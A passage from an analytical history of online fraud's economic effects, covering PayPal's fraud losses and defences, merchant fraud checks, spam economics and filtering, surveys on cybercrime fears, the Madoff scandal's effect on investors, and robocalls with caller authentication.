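Levchin said in the same talk that by June 2000 PayPal was losing "something like 12 million a month" to fraud. This figure cannot be right. PayPal (2001) told prospective shareholders that it had set aside $2.6 million for transaction losses in April to June 2000, and $11.0 million for the whole year. Its total payment volume in those three months was $249 million, so a loss of $12 million a month would have been about 14% of payments, whereas Levchin put the worst rate at "well above 1%". He may have been remembering PayPal's total operating loss, which was about $11 million a month that quarter, excluding the amortisation of goodwill.

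The real losses still endangered PayPal. In the worst episode, from July to October 2000, thieves ran up $5.7 million in unauthorised charges. PayPal's provision for losses in the third quarter was more than twice its revenue. Levchin recalled that fraud was at one point so high that Visa had the right to cut PayPal off, and MasterCard later fined the company for its excessive chargebacks in the second half of 2000.

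PayPal's engineers and managers responded with several measures.

- New users had to read a row of distorted letters, which people could do easily and the software of the time could not. Levchin said that sign-ups fell by half overnight, which matched his estimate of how many had been fake.
- To prove that they owned a bank account, users had to report the amounts of two deposits of between 1 and 99 cents that PayPal had made to it. Verified users could pay straight from the bank, which was cheaper for PayPal than a card. The share of payments made by card fell from 81% in the second quarter of 2000 to 49% in the first quarter of 2001.
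- Unverified users could not send more than $250 by card until June 2001, when the limit rose to $1,000.
- PayPal's *Form 10-K* (2002), its annual report, describes two internal programs. ILYA looked for suspicious payments entering or leaving the system, and IGOR traced patterns among accounts to limit the damage once stolen money was inside.

Provisions for losses fell from 1.2% of payment volume in the third quarter of 2000 to 0.3% in the second quarter of 2001. Levchin's percentages show the same decline, reaching 0.27% by early 2004, which suggests that he remembered the rates better than the dollar amounts.

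PayPal's efforts to stop fraud also hurt honest users. It froze the accounts of people who had received money from a suspicious source, often unknowingly. Salon's *Losing faith in PayPal* describes a Texan who invested in gold for clients and was locked out of more than $20,000, even after sending proof that his customers had used their own cards. A woman who ran a computer-training business stopped using the service because it treated suspected fraud like actual fraud and blamed the recipient. According to Snopes, PayPal agreed in 2004 to pay $9.25 million to settle lawsuits over restricted accounts.

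Yet the number of PayPal accounts rose in every quarter of the crisis, from 0.8 million in March 2000 to 5.5 million that December and 12.8 million a year later. When PayPal raised its fees, some customers left in protest but came back because they found no other way to get paid online.

They had so few alternatives partly because rivals were disappearing. Thiel told Salon that PayMe, PayPlace, PayPro and ExchangePath had gone out of business because of fraud. PayPal also said in its prospectus that fraud had caused several competitors to close or shrink. According to Levchin, as the thieves got better at stealing, they destroyed every company that could not keep up.

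All of this testimony comes from the winner. Its rivals also had to compete with the money it paid people to join, and from the summer of 2000 venture capital had all but dried up. Fraud probably finished off some firms that would have struggled anyway. The services still competing in late 2001 mostly had a large company behind them, such as Yahoo, Citigroup, Western Union or eBay with Wells Fargo, and could absorb losses that would bankrupt a start-up.

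### The defences

Ordinary web shops did not have PayPal's engineers, so they relied on checks that card companies and vendors supplied.

Address verification compares the billing address the shopper types with the one the issuing bank holds. About three-quarters of the sellers in CyberSource's 2003 survey used it. It stops a thief who has only a card number, but not one who also has the owner's address. Thieves increasingly had both, some of them through phishing (messages that trick people into entering their details). ClearCommerce, another vendor, found address verification largely ineffective on its own. American Express noticed that an order was about twice as likely to be fraudulent if the delivery address differed from the billing address, so it began checking delivery addresses too, and guaranteed payment on orders that passed.

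The card security code is the short number printed on the card. It is not stored in the magnetic stripe, so a thief who has copied the stripe does not have it. In the Merchant Risk Council's survey, 53% of sellers rated the code among the most effective tools. A thief can still get the code by tricking the owner into typing it in.

Risk scoring combines many weak signals. A seller's software might add points for an order from a computer far from the cardholder's home, a card number on a list of bad ones, or ten orders in quick succession on numbers from the same bank, which suggests that someone is guessing account numbers. The seller accepts orders with low scores, refuses those with high scores and has a person review the rest. By 2003 sellers were reviewing 23% of orders by hand, and most of those turned out to be legitimate.

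These tools could only estimate whether the buyer was the cardholder. If the cardholder later denied the purchase, the seller lost the money even if the order had scored well. More than 70% of online chargebacks were denials of this kind, according to MasterCard, and some came from customers who had in fact placed the order.

Card companies tried twice to verify who was buying. The first attempt, Secure Electronic Transactions (SET), was a joint Visa and MasterCard standard that relied on digital certificates. It failed because, according to a Gartner analyst, most consumers would not take the extra steps.

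The second was 3-D Secure, which Visa sold as Verified by Visa and MasterCard as SecureCode. The shopper typed a password, which the issuing bank checked in place of a signature. If the seller used the system, the issuing bank, rather than the seller, bore the loss from a disputed purchase. This gave sellers a strong reason to join, but 52% of sellers with an opinion told CyberSource that the password step interfered with checkout. Few shoppers wanted a password because few shops asked for one, and shops saw little point in asking while so few shoppers had one. Visa solved this problem by protecting participating sellers even when the cardholder had not enrolled.

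Visa reported that chargebacks at four big merchants fell from about 200 a month to under 20 in 2003. The drop mostly reflects the change in liability, since a fraud that the bank now pays for does not appear as a chargeback to the seller. That change helped sellers greatly, but the drop is weak evidence of how many thieves the password stopped.

### What the defences cost

Every check also turns away some honest customers, and for a seller with thin margins that is often the right choice. The camera shop loses $17.50 by refusing an honest order and $100 by accepting a fraudulent one, so it should refuse any order with more than about a 15% chance of fraud (17.5 ÷ 117.5). An order just above that line is nearly six times as likely to be honest as fraudulent. A shop selling a $100 download that costs nothing to copy could accept orders with up to about an 83% chance of fraud, as long as it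 stayed within the card networks' chargeback limits.

Digital Transactions reported from the 2003 survey that for each fraudulent order, sellers refused up to four others on suspicion. That count includes every refused order, many of which must have been fraudulent, so it does not show that sellers lost four good orders for every fraud, though people have read it that way. Schuman (2006), in *How Many Falsely Flagged Fraudulent Orders Are Retailers Rejecting?*, pressed CyberSource on how many refused orders were honest. Sellers that year refused about 4% of orders, and about 1% of the orders they accepted proved fraudulent. CyberSource guessed that honest orders wrongly refused made up about 0.8% of all orders, or one refusal in five. Schuman thought this figure far too precise, because retailers almost never contacted the people they had turned away and so nobody could know the true number.

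If the guess is right, sellers turned away roughly one honest order for each fraud they let through. For every 1,000 orders, the camera shop would lose $140 from eight wrong refusals and $1,000 from ten frauds. The refusals would cost more if the customers never came back, as Schuman thought likely.

The direct cost of the defences was moderate. In 2003, 17% of sellers in the Merchant Risk Council's survey spent more than 2% of their revenue on fraud prevention. By 2009, median spending in CyberSource's survey was 0.3% of revenue, about half of which went to staff who reviewed orders. Adding the 1.2% that sellers lost to fraud brings the total cost to around 1.5% of revenue.

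Sellers also became better at telling honest customers from thieves. They refused 4.2% of orders in 2007 and 2.4% in 2009, yet the share of accepted orders that proved fraudulent also fell. Digital Transactions' *Online Fraud Rate Drops, But 'Cleaner' Fraud Poses a Bigger Threat* reports that both rates were nearly flat in 2010, when sellers refused 2.7% of orders and 0.9% of accepted orders proved fraudulent.

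### Did fear of fraud delay web shopping?

Many internet users worried about shopping online, but most of them did it anyway. *Online Shopping* (Horrigan, 2008), which reports a 2007 telephone survey of 2,400 US adults, found that 75% of internet users did not like giving out their card number or personal information online. But 66% had bought something online, so at least 41% of internet users were in both groups. The share of all adults who had ever bought a product online rose from 22% in June 2000 to 50% in August 2006.

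Horrigan also estimated that if the worried three-quarters had felt more confident, 73% of internet users would have shopped online, seven points more than actually did. The estimate held income, age and other attitudes constant. He found smaller effects for faster connections (six points) and for winning over people who thought online shopping inconvenient (three points). The worry was greatest among the poor. In households with incomes under $25,000, 44% strongly disliked giving out their details, compared with 25% in those above $100,000.

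An increase of seven percentage points from 66% would mean about 11% more shoppers. If the additional shoppers had spent as much as existing ones, sales would also have been 11% higher. Online retail was growing at 21% a year in 2007, fast enough to reach that level in about six months, so by this estimate fear set web shopping back by about that long.

This estimate could be too high or too low. It may be too high because some people who said they worried about using cards may have had no interest in shopping online, so easing the worry would not have brought them in. The newcomers would also have been poorer than average and would probably have spent less. It may be too low because it leaves out nervous shoppers who bought less than they would have liked, honest customers whom sellers refused, and the price increases that sellers made to cover fraud. The estimate also covers fear of any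 misuse of personal details, not only card fraud.

The sales figures show no sign of a longer delay. Growth was fastest in 2002, when CyberSource's fraud rate was still 2.9%, and slowest in 2009, when it was 1.2% and the country was in a deep recession. In the early years, sales stalled only in the first three quarters of 2001, when they stayed between $7.6 billion and $7.8 billion a quarter. The collapse of the dot-com companies and a recession are enough to explain the stall, and PayPal's payment volume rose by 44% over the same three quarters even though it was a favourite target of the thieves. From 2002 to 2010 online retail grew by 17.9% a year while retail as a whole grew by 2.6%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2010*.

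The only businesses that anyone has named as killed by fraud are the small payment services on Thiel's list. Chargebacks must have closed some small web shops too, but nobody knows how many. Even CyberSource's peak rate for the whole industry was close to the share of revenue that mobile carriers had lost at the height of cloning, and both industries grew quickly while bearing these losses. The 900-number business, where callers disputed a far larger share of charges, shrank. A fast-growing business seems able to bear fraud losses of a few per cent of revenue while it builds defences, at least when customers get their money back.

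## Spam and the use of email, 1998 to 2012

Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, grew from 7% of all email in April 2001 to 50% in September 2003, according to figures from the filtering company Brightmail in Freedom to Tinker's *New Survey of Spam Trends* (2004). A quarter of American email users said in 2003 that spam had made them use email less. But the share of internet users who had email was the same in 2007 as in 2003, probably because mail providers removed most spam before anyone saw it. Spam cost providers and users far more than it earned spammers, and it helped a few large companies take over much of the world's email.

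Much spam was not strictly fraud. In a study described in Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), researchers bought goods from spam advertisements, and almost every completed payment led to a delivery, although many of the goods were counterfeit. But forged sender names and misleading subject lines were common, and 13% of email users in early 2005 had at some time answered an email offer that turned out to be phony, according to Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam* (2005).

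### Why there was so much of it

Advertising by post costs at least $250 per thousand addresses, and about 2% of recipients respond, so each response costs roughly $12. Spammers for hire charged less than $80 per *million* addresses. To find out how many recipients of spam bought anything, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (*Spamalytics*, 2008) infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that follow a criminal's orders). They ran eight of the relay machines that passed orders to Storm's computers, and edited those orders so that the spam linked to harmless copies of the spammers' shops. The copies recorded attempts to buy but took no card details.

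The team edited 345 million advertisements for an online pharmacy in this way. Blacklists of known spam-sending computers stopped three-quarters of them, and the 82 million that got through produced 28 attempts to buy, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012). That is about one sale for every 3 million messages delivered, or every 12 million sent. At $80 per million messages, the mailing would have cost nearly $1,000 per sale, more than a spammer on a typical 40% commission could have earned from an order of pills. The senders must have paid much less, probably because they ran their own botnet, which used other people's computers and electricity.

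Sending another million messages cost a spammer almost nothing, so the best response to a low sales rate was to send more. Recipients lost time to spam, and mail providers had to spend money on equipment to handle it. In the decision rule, spam mainly raised c, the cost of precautions. Most users lost no money to it, so there was nothing to refund.

### What users said and what they did

In June 2003 Orson Swindle, an FTC commissioner, told Congress that "Spam is about to kill the 'killer app' of the Internet". The Pew Internet & American Life Project, a non-partisan research group, tested that fear in four telephone surveys, each of about 2,200 American adults. The percentages in the table are shares of email users, a slightly smaller group than internet users.

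| Survey | Internet users in the sample | Use email less because of spam | Trust email less because of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 1,380 | 25% | 52% |
| February–March 2004 | 1,371 | 29% | 62% |
| January–February 2005 | 1,421 | 22% | 53% |
| February–March 2007 | 1,492 | 19% | 55% |

The 2003 results come from Fallows (2003), in *Spam*, and the 2004 results from Pew Research Center's *The CAN-SPAM Act has not helped most email users so far* (2004), which gave the trust figure as 63%; later reports give 62%. Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007) compares the whole series with actual email use. The share of internet users who had email was 91% in both February 2003 and February 2007. It was 92% in May 2011, when 61% of online adults used email on an average day, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and email still top the list of most popular online activities* (2011).

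In 2007, 55% of email users had lost some trust in email but only 19% said they used it less, so at least 36% had lost trust without reporting that they used it less. Distrust of a channel is a poor guide to whether people will leave it. Most users could tell a friend's message from an advertisement, and they applied the decision rule one message at a time. In 2003, 86% said they usually deleted spam immediately. By 2007 more people were receiving more spam, but the share who called it a big problem had fallen to 18%. Even among those who called it a big problem, only 37% said they used email less.

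The surveys cannot show how much email people would have sent without spam. The 91% includes anyone who used email at all, even a person who went from twenty messages a day to two, and it had little room to rise. People who say that spam has cut their use are comparing their habits with what they imagine they would do without it, and may be sending more email than ever. Pew surveyed a new sample each time instead of following the same people, and its response rate in 2007 was 29%, according to Pew Research Center. Both are reasons for caution about small changes.

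The answers allow a rough estimate of the largest plausible effect. In 2003, 60% of those who had cut back, or 15% of all email users, said that spam had reduced their use "in a big way". Suppose that they halved their email and the other 10% who had cut back reduced theirs by a tenth. If everyone had started from the same volume, the total would have fallen by 8.5%. A loss of that size would matter to a mail provider, but most email use would have continued.

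### A hundred dollars of cost for each dollar earned

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, a ratio of about 100 to 1. In an earlier version of the paper, Reiley and Rao (2012) calculated that the ratio for car theft was a third as high.

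Most of the cost was users' time. The economist Joshua Gans, who discussed the paper at a conference, explains the calculation in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*. Rao and Reiley assumed that a person spends five seconds on each spam message that gets past the filter, and they valued that time at $25 an hour, or about 3.5 cents a message. Their total for users' time was $14 billion, which implies about 1.1 billion such messages a day. They estimated that technology cost another $6.5 billion, roughly the annual revenue of the security company Symantec. Providers needed more than five times the server capacity they would have needed without spam, according to a passage of the paper quoted by Hern (2012) in *The economics of spam*. The revenue estimate is based on experiments like the one on Storm.

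Gans thought one second per message was more realistic, which cuts the cost of users' time to $2.8 billion. That makes the total $9.3 billion and the ratio about 47 to 1. He also pointed out that money spent on filters is income for security firms, so not all of it is a loss to society.

An hourly wage may also overstate the value of the time lost. Five minutes a day spent on spam, which was not unusual for personal accounts in 2003, comes to about $760 a year at $25 an hour, and few people would have paid that much to get rid of it.

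The revenue estimate is no more certain. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the owners of the botnet behind a third of spam kept $2.7 million, which would scale up to only about $8 million for all spam. Rao and Reiley instead counted everything that customers paid, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. A lower revenue figure would push the ratio well above 100.

Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) treat honest commercial spam as ordinary advertising, which some recipients want. Some clearly did, since 5% of email users, or more than six million people, had bought something from an unsolicited email by 2004. But each of them would have had to gain about $1,500 a year to offset even the $9.3 billion. The costs were clearly many times the spammers' takings, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

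Rao and Reiley also estimated that if firms stopped fighting spam, users would receive about 100 times as much, at a nominal cost of more than $1 trillion a year. They concluded that email would then probably not be a popular way to communicate. Gans accordingly describes the $8 billion to $20 billion a year as the price of keeping email open to strangers. That spending kept email use steady at 91% in Pew's surveys, so the surveys do not show that email would have survived spam without it.

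### How providers contained it

Filters were the main defense against spam, and they relied on users' reports. When many people marked a message as spam, the provider's software also diverted other messages with the same words and links. Spammers responded by using odd spellings ("VIagrA") and constantly creating new links. They also used fake accounts to mark their messages as "not spam". In four months of Yahoo Mail data from 2009, 63% of "not spam" votes came from accounts that had never marked anything as spam.

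Once providers used blacklists to refuse mail from known spam computers, spammers moved to botnets, because infected home computers had no history of sending spam. They also opened free accounts in bulk with the big providers, which responded with the same kind of distorted-letter test that PayPal had used. Spammers then hired people to read the letters, and the price of a thousand solved tests fell from nearly $10 in 2007 to $1 in 2009. Yahoo received 2.5 million sign-ups a day in 2011. It closed a quarter of the new accounts immediately and another quarter within a week.

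The filtering company MessageLabs found that spam rose from 40% of email in 2003 to 73% in 2004, but users saw little of this increase. In Pew's survey at the start of 2005, 28% of people with personal accounts said they were getting more spam than a year earlier, 22% said less, and 47% had noticed no change.

Email, like the early mobile phone, let senders state their own identity, so anyone could put a bank's address in the "From" line, as phishing messages often did. Two sender authentication standards from the mid-2000s made this forgery harder. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of an internet domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message with a secret key, and the receiving server checks the signature against a public key that the domain's owner publishes. A spammer can still buy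 a new domain for a few dollars and sign everything correctly. Authentication mainly lets a filter keep a reliable record of each domain's behaviour, so that a bank's good reputation helps only the bank's own mail.

Investigators also attacked the botnets. Rustock, the largest on record, had infected more than a million computers and could send 30 billion messages a day. Microsoft, the drug company Pfizer, the security firm FireEye and researchers at the University of Washington located the computers controlling it, and American and Dutch courts let them seize the machines in March 2011. Worldwide spam fell by a third at about the same time. However, spammers had recovered from earlier setbacks, and new infected computers were cheap.

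Sellers who advertised through spam could replace a lost web address in minutes, but finding a new bank to process their card payments took weeks, and the old bank often kept the money it was holding against chargebacks. In the study that Virus Bulletin describes, three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, processed the payments for 95% of spam-advertised goods. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tested what happened when such banks came under pressure. Over two years they placed 676 orders with 40 sales networks and noted which bank handled the payment for each of the 429 that went through. Over the same period, owners of drug and software brands were making test purchases and reporting the sellers' accounts to the card networks, which could fine the banks. A reported account usually disappeared within 30 days.

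The effect of complaints depended on persistence. After 48 accounts that had drawn complaints closed, the sellers moved to a new bank in 33 cases and stayed with the same bank in 5. In the other 10 (21%), the researchers could not buy from them again, but the same was true of 18% of accounts that closed without a complaint, so the main effect of a single complaint was delay and expense for the seller. In November 2011, however, one software maker targeted every network selling counterfeit copies of its products, along with each new account they opened. Within weeks, members of a Russian-language forum were writing that all the software networks had closed, although two had survived by dropping that company's products.

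Online pharmacies, which had more money and faced less consistent complaints, adapted. Some told the card networks that they were grocers or cosmetics shops. Others asked new customers for a photo of their identity card to keep out undercover buyers, and one marketer complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. Some orders in the study may therefore have failed because sellers had spotted the researchers, not because they had no bank. McCoy was still watching counterfeit sellers dodge such tracing years later, and he says in Global Security Mag's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks* that they adapt to anything tried against them.

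The law did less. The CAN-SPAM Act, in force from 1 January 2004, let marketers send unsolicited email as long as they gave a genuine return address and a way to opt out, and it set prison terms for senders who forged their identity. Two months later, most users told Pew that they were getting as much spam as before, or more. Freedom to Tinker objected that a standstill would be a success, since spam had been growing so fast. That was a fair reading of two months' data, but MessageLabs' figures for all of 2004 show that spam kept growing. Users noticed an improvement only in pornographic spam. The share who had received any fell from 71% in 2004 to 52% in 2007, perhaps partly because of the Act.

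### Fewer and larger mail providers

Spam filtering works better at scale. A provider with a hundred million accounts sees a new spam campaign within minutes because many users report it at once, while a small firm running its own mail server sees a few odd messages. Reiley and Rao concluded that these economies of scale had helped to concentrate email among a few providers. Gans made the same point about Yahoo, Microsoft and Google, and added that spam had therefore benefited them somewhat.

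Email delivery became harder for small senders. Suppose a large provider receives 1,000 messages from servers it has never dealt with, and 950 are spam. If it diverts them all to spam folders, its users avoid 950 nuisances but miss 50 genuine messages. Hardly anyone complains, because the intended readers do not know that the messages exist. In 2007, 46% of email users never or almost never looked in their spam folder. A provider that blocked all mail from another large provider would get complaints within the hour. Like the owner of a good car in Akerlof's used-car market, an honest small sender cannot easily prove its quality, and the usual solution is to pay a large company to send the mail.

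Fallows predicted in 2003 that stopping spam would make email "more regulated, more monitored, more closed-door". Rao and Reiley's $20 billion figure covers time and technology costs, but not the costs to newsletters, clubs and small firms whose messages went unread or that gave up running their own email.

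## Phishing, data breaches and robocalls, 2005 to 2022

In surveys from these years, between an eighth and almost half of internet users said that fear of crime had made them do less online. Records of what people did show much smaller effects on everyday payments, but a large and lasting effect on investment advisers after Bernard Madoff's fraud. The effect was worst for phone calls from strangers. Robocalls, which are dialled automatically and usually play a recording, led most Americans to stop answering unknown numbers, and caller authentication has not reversed this.

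The fear was out of proportion to most people's losses. Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate that about 0.4% of internet users a year gave their passwords to phishing sites. They also cite an average loss of $572 per victim, which they consider badly inflated. Even if everyone who gave up a password had lost that much, the expected loss would have been about $2.30 a year per user, before any refund.

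### What people say they avoid

*Measuring the Influence of Perceived Cybercrime Risk on Online Service Avoidance* (Riek, Böhme and Moore, 2015) uses a March 2012 European Commission survey of 26,593 people, interviewed face to face in 27 countries. Of the 17,773 internet users in the analysis, 18% said concern about cybercrime made them less likely to shop online, and 15% said the same of online banking.

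The researchers then estimated the link between worry and avoidance on a standardised scale, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.17 for shopping and 0.09 for banking. On its own, a link of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the differences between people in how much they avoid shopping online. Having been a victim raised worry (0.26), but its effect on avoiding online shops through worry was only about 0.05.

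Users' confidence mattered more than their experience of fraud. Among the most confident users, 53% had received fraudulent emails, compared with 21% of the least confident, who probably spent less time online. Yet only 9% of the most confident said they were less likely to bank online, compared with 24% of the least confident. The group with the most exposure to fraud had the lowest p, the perceived risk in the decision rule.

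The survey question named cybercrime as the cause, so people who had never wanted to bank online could give crime as a respectable reason for not doing so. The data also do not measure how useful people found these services. A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Persistent Impact of Cybercrime on the Societal Level* (Riek, Abramova and Böhme, 2017), added two more rounds of the survey.

| Share of EU internet users | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
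|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about online shopping fraud | 49.0% | 42.1% | 55.7% |
| Less likely to shop online because of cybercrime | 17.7% | 16.8% | 13.3% |
| Shop online | 52.6% | 50.4% | 56.8% |
| Less likely to bank online because of cybercrime | 14.6% | 14.8% | 12.2% |
| Bank online | 48.4% | 48.4% | 54.0% |

Between 2012 and 2014, worry and use both rose. In every survey round, worried people were more likely to say that they avoided online shops and banks, so fear may well have held some people back while others joined. Fear probably also changed where people shopped. About a third of users in each round said they visited only websites they knew and trusted, which favors established shops over new ones.

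Each round surveyed different people, so the results can't show whether individuals became less afraid. The share who said they gave out less personal information also fell from 37% to 12% in two years. That drop seems more likely to come from a change in how the survey collected answers than from a change in behaviour, which is a reason for caution about small changes elsewhere in the table.

American survey answers look more alarming. *Lack of Trust in Internet Privacy and Security* (Goldberg 2016) reports a July 2015 survey for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. Of more than 41,000 online households, 45% said that privacy or security worries had stopped them in the past year from doing at least one of four things online: making a financial transaction, buying something, posting on a social network or voicing a controversial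 opinion. Among households that named identity theft as a worry, 35% had held back from a financial transaction, compared with 18% of the rest. With other factors held constant, NTIA staff still found a gap of 16 percentage points.

The 45% overstates the effect of fraud because it counts a household that abandoned one purchase on a dubious site the same as one that never shops online, and it includes people who kept quiet because they feared government surveillance. The share fell to 33% in 2017, according to NTIA, and was 35% in 2019, according to *Nearly Three-Fourths of Online Households Continue to Have Digital Privacy and Security Concerns* (Cao, 2021). About a fifth of households reported a breach or similar crime in each of the three surveys. Reports of identity theft to the FTC rose from about 490,000 in 2015 to over 1.3 million in 2020, while the share of households worried about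 it fell by nine percentage points between 2015 and 2019.

### A breach that hit one group

Shortly before the 2015 interviews began, the US Office of Personnel Management announced that intruders might have obtained the personnel records of current and former federal employees. A month later it reported another incident, which may have exposed 21.5 million Social Security numbers. NTIA asked its questions alongside the government's employment survey, so its analysts could separate households with a federal employee from the others.

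In 2015, 36% of the federal households reported a breach in the past year, twice the share among other households. They were also more likely to have held back from each online activity in the survey, though NTIA reports a gap of only four points for posting on social networks (30% against 26%). By November 2017 the gaps in online activity had nearly disappeared, although 28% of federal households still reported a breach, compared with 20% of the others.

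This is close to a natural experiment, and it suggests that even a very serious breach changes people's stated behaviour by a few points and that the effect wears off within about two years. But NTIA had not asked these questions before the breach, so federal employees may have been more cautious all along. The stolen numbers also included those of people who had never worked for the government, which would make the gap smaller than the true effect.

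### What payment records show

The Dutch central bank had a daily count of every debit card payment that Dutch residents made at shop terminals in the Netherlands from 2005 to 2008, which is better evidence than survey answers. Kosse (2011), in *Do Newspaper Articles on Card Fraud Affect Debit Card Usage?*, compared these counts with 1,586 articles mentioning skimming, in which thieves copy a card's magnetic stripe and capture its PIN. The articles came from 54 newspapers. Her model allowed for the day of the week, the month, holidays, rainfall and the steady growth of card use.

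On days when newspapers carried stories about skimming at shop terminals or ticket machines, people made 1.2% fewer card payments. In her model, about six millimetres of rain has the same effect. The dip was gone the next day. Stories about skimming at cash machines seemed to raise card payments by 1.1% a day later, perhaps because people avoided the machines and paid by card instead. This rise is barely statistically significant in one of her two models and not significant in the other.

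A later version, *Do newspaper articles on card fraud affect debit card usage?*, found that the size of the effect depended mainly on how often such articles appeared, and that the effect neither lasted nor built up over time. For comparison, *Does a public campaign influence debit card usage?* found that a national campaign to promote debit cards, which began in 2007, raised their use by 2%.

These are records of behaviour, so they avoid the main fault of the surveys. But the method can detect only sudden changes. If years of bad news had slowly reduced confidence, the model's growth trend would have included the effect. The fraud was also small, at about 0.03% of debit card sales in 2009, and Dutch banks refunded victims who had taken reasonable care.

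### Madoff and the investors next door

Investors behaved very differently after December 2008, when Bernard Madoff's firm turned out to be a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) used the bankruptcy court's client list to find where about 10,000 victims lived. They compared investment advisers whose clients lived near many victims with advisers whose clients lived near few, before and after the scheme collapsed.

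Advisers lost 4.9% of the money they managed for each standard deviation increase in victims per resident in their clients' areas. Advisers with clients in heavily affected regions were over 40% more likely to close than comparable firms. Bank branches in postcodes with more victims took in about 4% more deposits, and at least 27% of the money withdrawn from advisers went into banks. There was no sign that the money came back, even four years later.

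Withdrawals across the industry came to an estimated $363 billion, more than twenty times the $17 billion in court-ordered restitution. Most of the people who withdrew money had therefore lost nothing to Madoff, though many probably knew someone who had. He had found many of his victims through Jewish charities and social circles, and the withdrawals were concentrated in areas with large Jewish populations. The rise in deposits faded within about ten miles of a branch. Clients withdrew less from advisers who also helped them with financial planning and so knew them better.

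The financial crisis could also explain the effect, since it was at its worst in the same months and hit places such as Florida, where many victims lived, especially hard. Madoff's clients were also older and richer than average, and such people may become cautious sooner. But the effect remained after the study controlled for local house prices and matched similar areas, and the two groups of areas had been moving in parallel beforehand. The $363 billion total is less certain because it extends a difference between areas to the whole industry, though half that sum would still be ten times the restitution.

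The decision rule explains most of the contrast with Dutch debit cards. A skimming victim could expect a refund, whereas a Madoff client could lose a lifetime's savings, so the unrefunded loss, L × (1 − r), was thousands of times larger. Investors could also easily move their money to an insured bank account. Madoff had been a registered adviser supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, so his fraud gave people a reason to doubt advisers in general, while skimming gave them no reason to suspect shopkeepers.

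### The price of lost confidence

Anderson and colleagues estimated in 2012 the cost to Britain of lost confidence in online shopping. In a 2010 survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 14% of UK consumers said that security concerns had kept them from buying online. Most of these people bought the same things in shops, so the economy lost only the savings from easier searching, which the researchers put at perhaps $700 million a year. Honest orders that sellers refused for fear of fraud added about $1.6 billion. The total is roughly ten times the £135 million (about $210 million) that British banks recorded as online card fraud in 2010.

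For banking, they multiplied the number of people who avoided it online, 16% of the population, by a saving of about $70 a year in support costs for each customer who switched. That gives $700 million for Britain, which they scaled up to $10 billion worldwide. They called the estimate highly uncertain. It could be too high because some of the 16% would have stayed with their branch anyway, or too low because banks could have closed branches and saved far more if nearly everyone had banked online.

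All of these figures are based on what people said they avoided. If only a quarter of them would really have changed their habits, the cost to banks would fall by three-quarters, but the lost confidence would still have cost several times as much as the thefts.

Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019) repeated the group's earlier work in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* and found much the same pattern. Payment fraud cost the typical citizen tens of dollars a year and the newer computer crimes only tens of cents, while defending against the criminals' infrastructure cost tens of dollars. In a talk, Clayton (2020), one of the team, put defence spending at about $100 a head. As with spam, some of that spending probably kept people using these services.

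The reassuring results for cards and online shops come from frauds in which someone other than the victim usually covered the loss, and such frauds make up a shrinking share of losses. *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* divides the losses that victims reported from 2021 to 2023 by whether banks and other intermediaries are usually liable. Losses for which they are usually liable fell from $915 million to $628 million. Losses from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to get a payment sent, grew from $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion, and the victim usually bears them.

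### Robocalls

Two features of the phone network made robocalls possible on a large scale. Internet calling cut the price of a call to a fraction of a cent, so robocallers, like spammers, could profit even if very few people responded. The network also displayed whatever number the caller's equipment supplied. In 2018 the FCC fined Adrian Abramovich, a Florida telemarketer, $120 million for making almost 97 million calls with false numbers over three months in 2016. Many displayed the recipient's own area code and next three digits, so they appeared to be local.

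YouMail, which sells a call-blocking app, extrapolated from its users' calls to estimate that Americans received about 30 billion robocalls in 2017 and 58.5 billion in 2019. The 2019 figure is roughly one call every two days for each person. Both estimates include wanted calls, such as pharmacy reminders. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had collected only $6,790 of the $208 million in fines it had imposed on robocallers since 2015.

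People responded to robocalls by not answering unknown numbers. When Pew surveyed Americans in July 2020, only 19% said they generally answered their mobile when an unknown number called. 67% said they didn't answer but checked for a voicemail, and 14% said they ignored the voicemail too. At the time, health departments were phoning people who might have caught Covid-19 from numbers that hardly anyone recognised.

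Robocalls disrupted hospitals, which can't ignore calls from unknown numbers because the caller may be a patient. Tufts Medical Center in Boston received more than 4,500 robocalls in about two hours one morning in 2018. The Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida told Congress that in 90 days it had received 6,600 calls that falsely displayed one of its own numbers, and that answering them took 65 hours of staff time.

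Robocalls were only partly to blame for pollsters' loss of respondents. The share of people who completed Pew's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, before the worst of the robocalls. It then held steady until 2016 and dropped to 6% by 2018, as robocalls surged. Pew moved most of its American polling online. Carriers began to mark suspicious calls "Scam Likely", and an honest firm that called many customers in one morning could get the same label. Some firms now pay a vendor to display their name and logo on the recipient's screen, much as small senders of email pay a large company to deliver it.

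### Signing the calls

The technical remedy is STIR/SHAKEN, which works much like DKIM in email. The carrier where a call starts attaches a digital signature covering the calling number, the number dialled and the time. The recipient's carrier checks the signature against the first carrier's public certificate. The signature also includes a grade. An A means that the first carrier knows the customer and that the customer has the right to use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but not whether the customer has that right. A C means that it knows only where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad.

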